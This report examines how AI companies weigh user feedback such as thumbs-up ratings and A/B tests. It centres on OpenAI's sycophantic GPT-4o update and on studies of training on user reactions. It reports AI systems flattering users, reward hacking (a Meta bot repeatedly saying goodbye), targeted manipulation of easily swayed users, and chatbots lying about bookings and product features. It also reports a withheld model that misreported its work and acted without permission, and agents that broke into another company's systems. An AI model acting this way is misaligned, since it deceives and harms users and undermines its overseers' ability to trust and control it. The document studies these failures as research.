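| Judges with written standards | Paid raters | Expert testers |
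| Live measure | Mainly clicks | Thumbs ratings, choices between answers, and use |
| Who liked the change | Raters | Users |
| Which evidence won | Raters' scores, according to Nayak | Users' reactions |

Unlike Google's raters, the testers had no score to set against the A/B test, which weakened their position. OpenAI's reviewers had to weigh experienced testers' belief that something was wrong against a measured improvement. Without a test for sycophancy, the reviewers couldn't tell how common or serious the flattery was.

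OpenAI's offline test results also supported the launch because, like Google's relevance scores for content farms, the tests didn't measure what had got worse. So this wasn't simply a conflict between experts and users.

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. Clicks were largely fresh evidence about Google's page-quality changes, but OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge the result. If a model is trained to earn approval, a rise in approval mainly shows that the training worked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. An A/B test that measures approval from people with the same quirks can't reveal that exploitation.

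The A/B test still provided some new information because it involved new conversations. If the model had learned to please users only on prompts like those in its training data, the test would have shown that. But the reviewers also needed evidence that didn't depend on whether users felt pleased, such as an expert check of a random sample of answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

People may return to a chatbot because it praises them, so the higher rate of daily return may not be better evidence, even though it resembles Bing's sessions per user. HH was the wrong version, yet it scored higher on both the usage measure and the thumbs ratings.

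OpenAI had other evidence that heavy use isn't always a good sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but it makes a rise in use hard to interpret without knowing who is using the chatbot more and why.

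### Usage targets inside OpenAI

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the move was controversial because some researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

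OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful. This is often true, as it is for a search engine, but the count of daily users includes people who return for praise as well as those who return for help with a spreadsheet.

User signals greatly increased the number of daily users. One person who worked on GPT-4o called the effect a "'wow' bump" in the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted. The article also reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

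Pressure to increase use continued after the failed update. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena.

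Neither memo proves that OpenAI went back to its old way of approving updates. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. But its reviewers still judged models at a company that had a target for daily use and no comparable public target for reducing flattery.

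### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- allow behaviour problems to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- let some volunteers try updates early and give direct feedback
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
- offer a choice of personalities
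- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The best evidence for the first promise is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report for the company's next major model. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal to discourage flattery during training. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. A version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers scored 0.040.

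OpenAI also used early A/B tests to measure sycophancy in a random sample of GPT-5's answers to real users. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI had used the A/B test for the April launch to find out whether users were pleased, but this measure drew on users' conversations without depending on their approval.

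If OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the scoring detects while flattering people in other ways, which these figures would miss. Oard made the same complaint about Google's IS score. Some outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's figures, though it concerns mental health rather than flattery in general. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who worked with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

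OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with its October 3 update and introduces new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. The addendum is also evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise to explain smaller updates, since the October release changed an existing model.

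The first major public example of a behaviour problem stopping a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

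In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch, and it later did so for a model that was only weeks from release. User ratings might not have revealed this fault, because someone whose AI agent falsely reports that it has finished a job may well press thumbs-up.

But the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was easier in one respect than the one in April 2025, because OpenAI now had test scores that showed the fault. There is also no public evidence that users had tried the model and liked it. OpenAI has shown that it will give up a more capable model because of its behaviour, but it has not yet shown publicly that it will reject a model over expert testers' bad feeling about it when users clearly prefer that model.

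OpenAI has also moved some tests to an earlier stage. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, describes alignment tests, which check how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend and can block even its use inside the company. OpenAI adopted them after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation that summer, so they weren't simply a result of the GPT-4o update. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports better results than the previous model's on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI built these tests from some of its hardest real conversations, so the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

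Outsiders have less evidence about whether expert testers now have more influence. In December 2025, executives reportedly overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The dispute wasn't specifically about sycophancy, but it shows that executives could still keep to a release date despite staff doubts.

OpenAI introduced a choice of personalities, such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This gives users more control, but someone vulnerable to flattery may choose the personality that flatters most.

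OpenAI also still learns from users' reactions. GPT-5 came with a router, which decides whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include which answers users prefer, when they switch models, and whether answers are correct. Users' preferences are less risky here than in training a model's personality, because users often know whether they wanted a quick answer. But those preferences could still lead the router to favor a model that sounds more agreeable, which is a reason to measure correctness too.

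### Other laboratories

Much less is public about how other laboratories weigh their users' ratings before a release. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI used one in a launch. Having such a test doesn't show how a company will act if the results conflict with its users' ratings. It also doesn't eliminate sycophancy, which Anthropic found to some degree in both companies' models when it tested OpenAI's alongside its own in 2025.

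LM Arena gives laboratories a shared source of user ratings. They can test an unreleased model there anonymously, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and see how it compares with competitors. Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on the leaderboard in November 2025, which added to the alarm that led to Altman's memo. A high ranking is valuable publicity, so laboratories have a reason to train their models to win votes.

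LM Arena voters see two answers to the same question, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate groups of users. They can reward a clear explanation or correct code. But they usually vote right after reading, before following the advice, so their votes have much the same weakness as thumbs ratings. If a laboratory trains on users' choices and then checks its progress on LM Arena, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems because the measures are similar.

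### What users can tell a laboratory

User feedback is still worth using despite the failed update. In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, in far more situations than a group of testers could imagine. Users know what they asked for and can often tell whether the answer helped. If a recipe leaves out an ingredient or code doesn't run, a thumbs-down from the person who tried it is better evidence than an expert's guess.

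Users also brought about the withdrawal. They complained publicly within two days, and OpenAI counted user feedback among the signals that convinced it something was wrong. The A/B test and the complaints could both have been accurate. A compliment may be pleasant once and irritating the tenth time, and people who complain online may differ from those who give thumbs ratings. Unlike a thumbs rating, a free-text complaint also includes a reason, such as "it calls everyone a genius".

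Experts can overlook changes in how people use a product. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't focused on people who turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had grown a lot in a year. A team of testers may not include anyone with the same need as a person asking a chatbot about their divorce.

Users' objections to GPT-5 are a harder case. OpenAI had made the model less flattering, and many people found it cold. Some felt they had lost a friend. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When OpenAI prepared to retire it for good on February 13, 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, though Fortune (2026) estimated this could be about 100,000 people. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

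Such attachment could be taken as proof of the problem by a safety team and of the product's value by the user. Thumbs ratings can't settle which is right, because a person who is getting better and one who is becoming dependent may both like every answer. Expert testers can't settle it by talking to the model themselves, either. OpenAI would need to follow these users over time and ask about their lives outside the chatbot.

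Users can also disagree about whether the fault has gone away. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some people still found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle this, but a laboratory can investigate the complaints by collecting the conversations that prompted them, having experts judge the answers without seeing the users' ratings, and adding any new kind of flattery to the tests for the next launch.

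## Experiments that train chatbots on user reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the chatbot's flattery came from the thumbs-up data. Other researchers have isolated the effect of user reactions by training versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much weight those reactions get. Others have checked whether the answers people rate highly help them.

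### Who presses the button, and when

A search user has to click a result to read the page, so ordinary use produces plenty of clicks. A chatbot user has little reason to rate an answer because they get it whether or not they rate it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages but rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%.

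With so few ratings, the totals depend heavily on which users give them. Suppose 9,000 out of 10,000 users are happy with an answer. If 0.5% of the happy users press thumbs-up and 5% of the unhappy ones press thumbs-down, the company receives 50 negative ratings and only 45 positive ones. If a warmer tone then made happy users twice as likely to press thumbs-up, the company would get 90 positive ratings, even though no more users were happy with the answer.

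A thumbs-up is a stated opinion, while a click is only a step toward a page. But a thumbs-up isn't necessarily better evidence, because people often give it before they have tried the advice. Search users also click before they have read the page, but the search engine can then record whether they come straight back to the results. A chatbot company usually can't find out whether a recipe worked or a friend accepted an apology.

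Nam and her colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative feeling in what developers typed next. They found it in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. One developer thanked the assistant for a suggestion that had fixed an error, so the message reported a result as well as an opinion. But most of the messages that expressed feeling were complaints, and Nam and her colleagues warn that a developer can be satisfied with code that is subtly wrong.

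### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train one of Meta's Llama models. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, but the researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings because hearts were more closely linked to continued use. New users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. Neither figure shows that earning more hearts makes people stay, because people who like a chatbot are likely both to rate its replies well and to keep using it.

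The researchers first trained a small model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They gave it a million examples, each containing the user's latest message, the reply and up to ten turns of the earlier conversation. They chose the examples so that 10% had hearts. The rest counted as negative examples, even if the user had liked the reply but hadn't pressed anything.

The predictions were very accurate on average. The researchers scored replies from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live A/B tests. Meta could therefore estimate, before showing a new version to users, whether it would earn more hearts.

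The researchers then used the predictor as a reward signal, alongside one for helpfulness and one for safety. The other two came from expert annotators' judgements, and these annotators have much the same role as Google's raters. Each signal had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, and training made it more likely to write answers like the one that scored best. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model.

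Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart signal. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight of hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
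| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even a million prompts gave an imprecise result. The moderate version's true gain could be anywhere from 7 to 187 hearts per million, and the aggressive version's from 187 to 374. Meta calculated these margins as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the real margins are probably wider.

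The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warm tone may be part of what people want. But the experiment offers no evidence that the answers became more accurate or useful, and the helpfulness score suggests they became less so.

The word "bye" became more common because people often give a heart as they finish a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart, so training rewarded the word even though it wasn't the reason for the hearts. The aggressive version started ending conversations for no good reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

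This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Meta saw obvious cases only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version also said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A chatbot that keeps ending conversations could lose users while its hearts go up, and the published results of the live test include only hearts.

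Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse. The predictor therefore gave some proper refusals low scores. Removing such cases from its training data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on the safety signal to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

In their introduction, Han and colleagues describe a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That description fits the moderate version better, because the version that gained 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score. The moderate version's smaller gain is the experiment's best evidence that a company can use such reactions with only a modest loss of helpfulness. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which might allow a goodbye when the user expects the conversation to end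 but prevent repeated goodbyes.

### Learning which users to flatter

The unwanted goodbyes from Meta's chatbot were easy to spot because it said them to all sorts of people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on thumbs-up data can also produce harmful behaviour that most users never see.

They used simulated users, since rewarding a chatbot for harming real people would be unethical. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The chatbot, a small Llama model that Meta had already trained for safety, learned from the good and bad ratings, talked to more simulated users and learned again. There were four kinds of conversation:

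- **Therapy:** a user wants support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs.
- **Booking:** a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- **Politics:** a user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political opinions and told users it had booked tickets when it hadn't. The users couldn't see that the booking had failed, so they rated the lie highly.

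Realistically, not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a mix of users in which only a small share were easily swayed. Each conversation came with a short description of the user, which might imply that the person was gullible or independent.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Twenty are easily swayed and give a thumbs-up only when the chatbot encourages them, while the other 980 give one only for honest advice. Training the chatbot to get more thumbs-ups can lead it to encourage the 20 and give honest advice to the rest.

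| Chatbot's behaviour | Thumbs-up from the 980 | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Encourages only the easily swayed | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The chatbot gets the most approval by encouraging only the 20. It can learn to do this without planning to exploit anyone, as long as the conversation contains clues about the user, because training strengthens whatever response got a thumbs-up after similar clues. In the experiment, this happened even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, and also when the descriptions differed in ways unrelated to gullibility.

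An A/B test would be a poor way to catch this, because in the example ratings go up by 2% and 98% of users see nothing wrong. An expert tester who talks to the chatbot like an independent person would also see only its good behaviour.

The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the chatbot remained harmful in the therapy conversations. But it did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the safeguard made the problem harder to find.

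The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets. The chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by using the weather to cast doubt on a trip, which the filter was worse at recognising.

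Standard tests often missed the problem, even when no safeguard was used. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the harmful chatbot scored the same as the original on these tests. Williams and colleagues recommend checking answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The results depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated users, and the researchers called their own advice conversations unrealistic. The models they used are also small by 2026 standards, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour too.

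Evidence from real users has since supported one of the experiment's main assumptions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged those that could lead users to believe something false or to let the chatbot make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. In some conversations, Claude agreed that people were persecuting the user, and in others it wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner.

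The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so some real people do reward answers that may be bad for them. The study doesn't show that Claude had learned to pick out these people, or that they would have disliked a better answer. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

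The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful belief, and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were neither much better nor much worse at avoiding these behaviours than answers picked at random.

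Flagged conversations became more common among the rated ones during 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the group of people giving ratings had changed. As a chatbot improves, for example, it fails at fewer simple tasks and gets fewer thumbs-down ratings for them, so emotional conversations make up more of the ratings. A company that keeps training on thumbs-up data may therefore be using ratings from a different group of people each year.

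### How people rate flattering advice

Ratings from ordinary use can't show what the same person would have thought of a different answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this by randomly assigning 2,405 people in the United States to flattering or critical advice.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, such as a conflict over household chores. The disputes came from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Each participant read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum users. One experiment also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it.

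In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All three experiments used seven-point scales for the main questions. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was after flattering advice.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
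| Quality of the advice | +9% | +15% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People who received flattering advice also trusted the adviser more and were more willing to ask it again. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, which are closer to real behaviour than ratings. Of those who had read critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice.

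A friendly tone did not affect how far people thought they were in the right. Participants trusted and liked the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

Users may have trouble reporting flattery because they don't recognise it. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants called the flattering and critical chatbots objective equally often. Chatbots seldom say directly that a user is right. When a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, one model called this "unconventional" and praised the motive.

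The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared flattery with condemnation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper. They told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. It isn't surprising that people preferred the praise, and they might have rated tactful, balanced advice just as highly. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

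It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, because the researchers asked for ambiguous situations and nobody judged them independently. Some participants may have been right to feel more confident after the chat. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery harms people's judgement, because in those the flattering advice contradicted a clear verdict from the forum.

Flattery was common in the chatbots people were using. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 forum posts in which other people had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so they don't show how newer models behave.

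### Ratings after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would give better ratings if they waited to see what happened. They used a shopping chatbot and simulated customers. Each customer wanted a certain feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, and chose between three products. Only the chatbot could see which products had the feature.

The researchers scored each decision by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid. Paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

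The researchers first trained the chatbot on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily, but the average score for decisions fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

In the other version, a language model simulated the purchase and showed customers what they had got before they rated the chatbot. Satisfaction and the quality of decisions then rose. A false claim can change what a customer expects from a television, but not its resolution, so lying no longer improved the chatbot's ratings. Liang and colleagues also tested both chatbots on real people, who made better decisions and were more satisfied with the one trained on later ratings.

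It is much harder to simulate what will happen if a customer follows advice about a marriage than to check whether a television has 8K resolution, and the customer may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

The Claude ratings show that feedback depends heavily on whether people notice the outcome. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, sometimes at once. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But when users had come to believe something false, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average, presumably because they still believed it. Asking for a rating a month later would help much more in the first kind of case than in the second.

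Experts can check advice without waiting for the outcome, and they may notice faults that users miss. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example by tracking their phones. Participants rated how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers with faults.

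Participants consistently preferred some chatbots to others, so their ratings weren't just random. But they agreed poorly on individual answers, which makes a real difference harder to detect. They also rated how easy the advice was to follow, and unsafe advice can be easy to follow.

### When users explain what went wrong

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much written complaints help a model correct its answers. They had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had objected to in real conversations, with and without seeing the objection. They also made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, with feedback about the planted errors. In one example, they changed a command for deleting inactive accounts so that it would delete every account.

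| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The results for the planted errors are stronger evidence than those for the real complaints. Another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed well with human checkers on the planted errors but only weakly on the real complaints. The experiment also corrected single answers and didn't train a chatbot on the feedback, so it doesn't show how much such training would improve one.

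Training on every complaint would also cause problems, because some complaints apply only to the user who made them. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and only later mention that it has to be vegan. That complaint is useful for this user, but a chatbot that learned from it might give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers estimated that only 48% of the real complaints applied to other people who asked the same question.

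Some earlier studies had concluded that user feedback hardly helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues partly blame the language models that judged the results. They asked a strong model to compare revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when the larger model had written the revisions, and 54% when the smaller one had.

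Models also seem worse at judging problems they can't solve themselves. When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions of answers with planted errors, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% if it had needed the feedback. A laboratory that uses a language model to select complaints for training may therefore discard some of the most useful ones.
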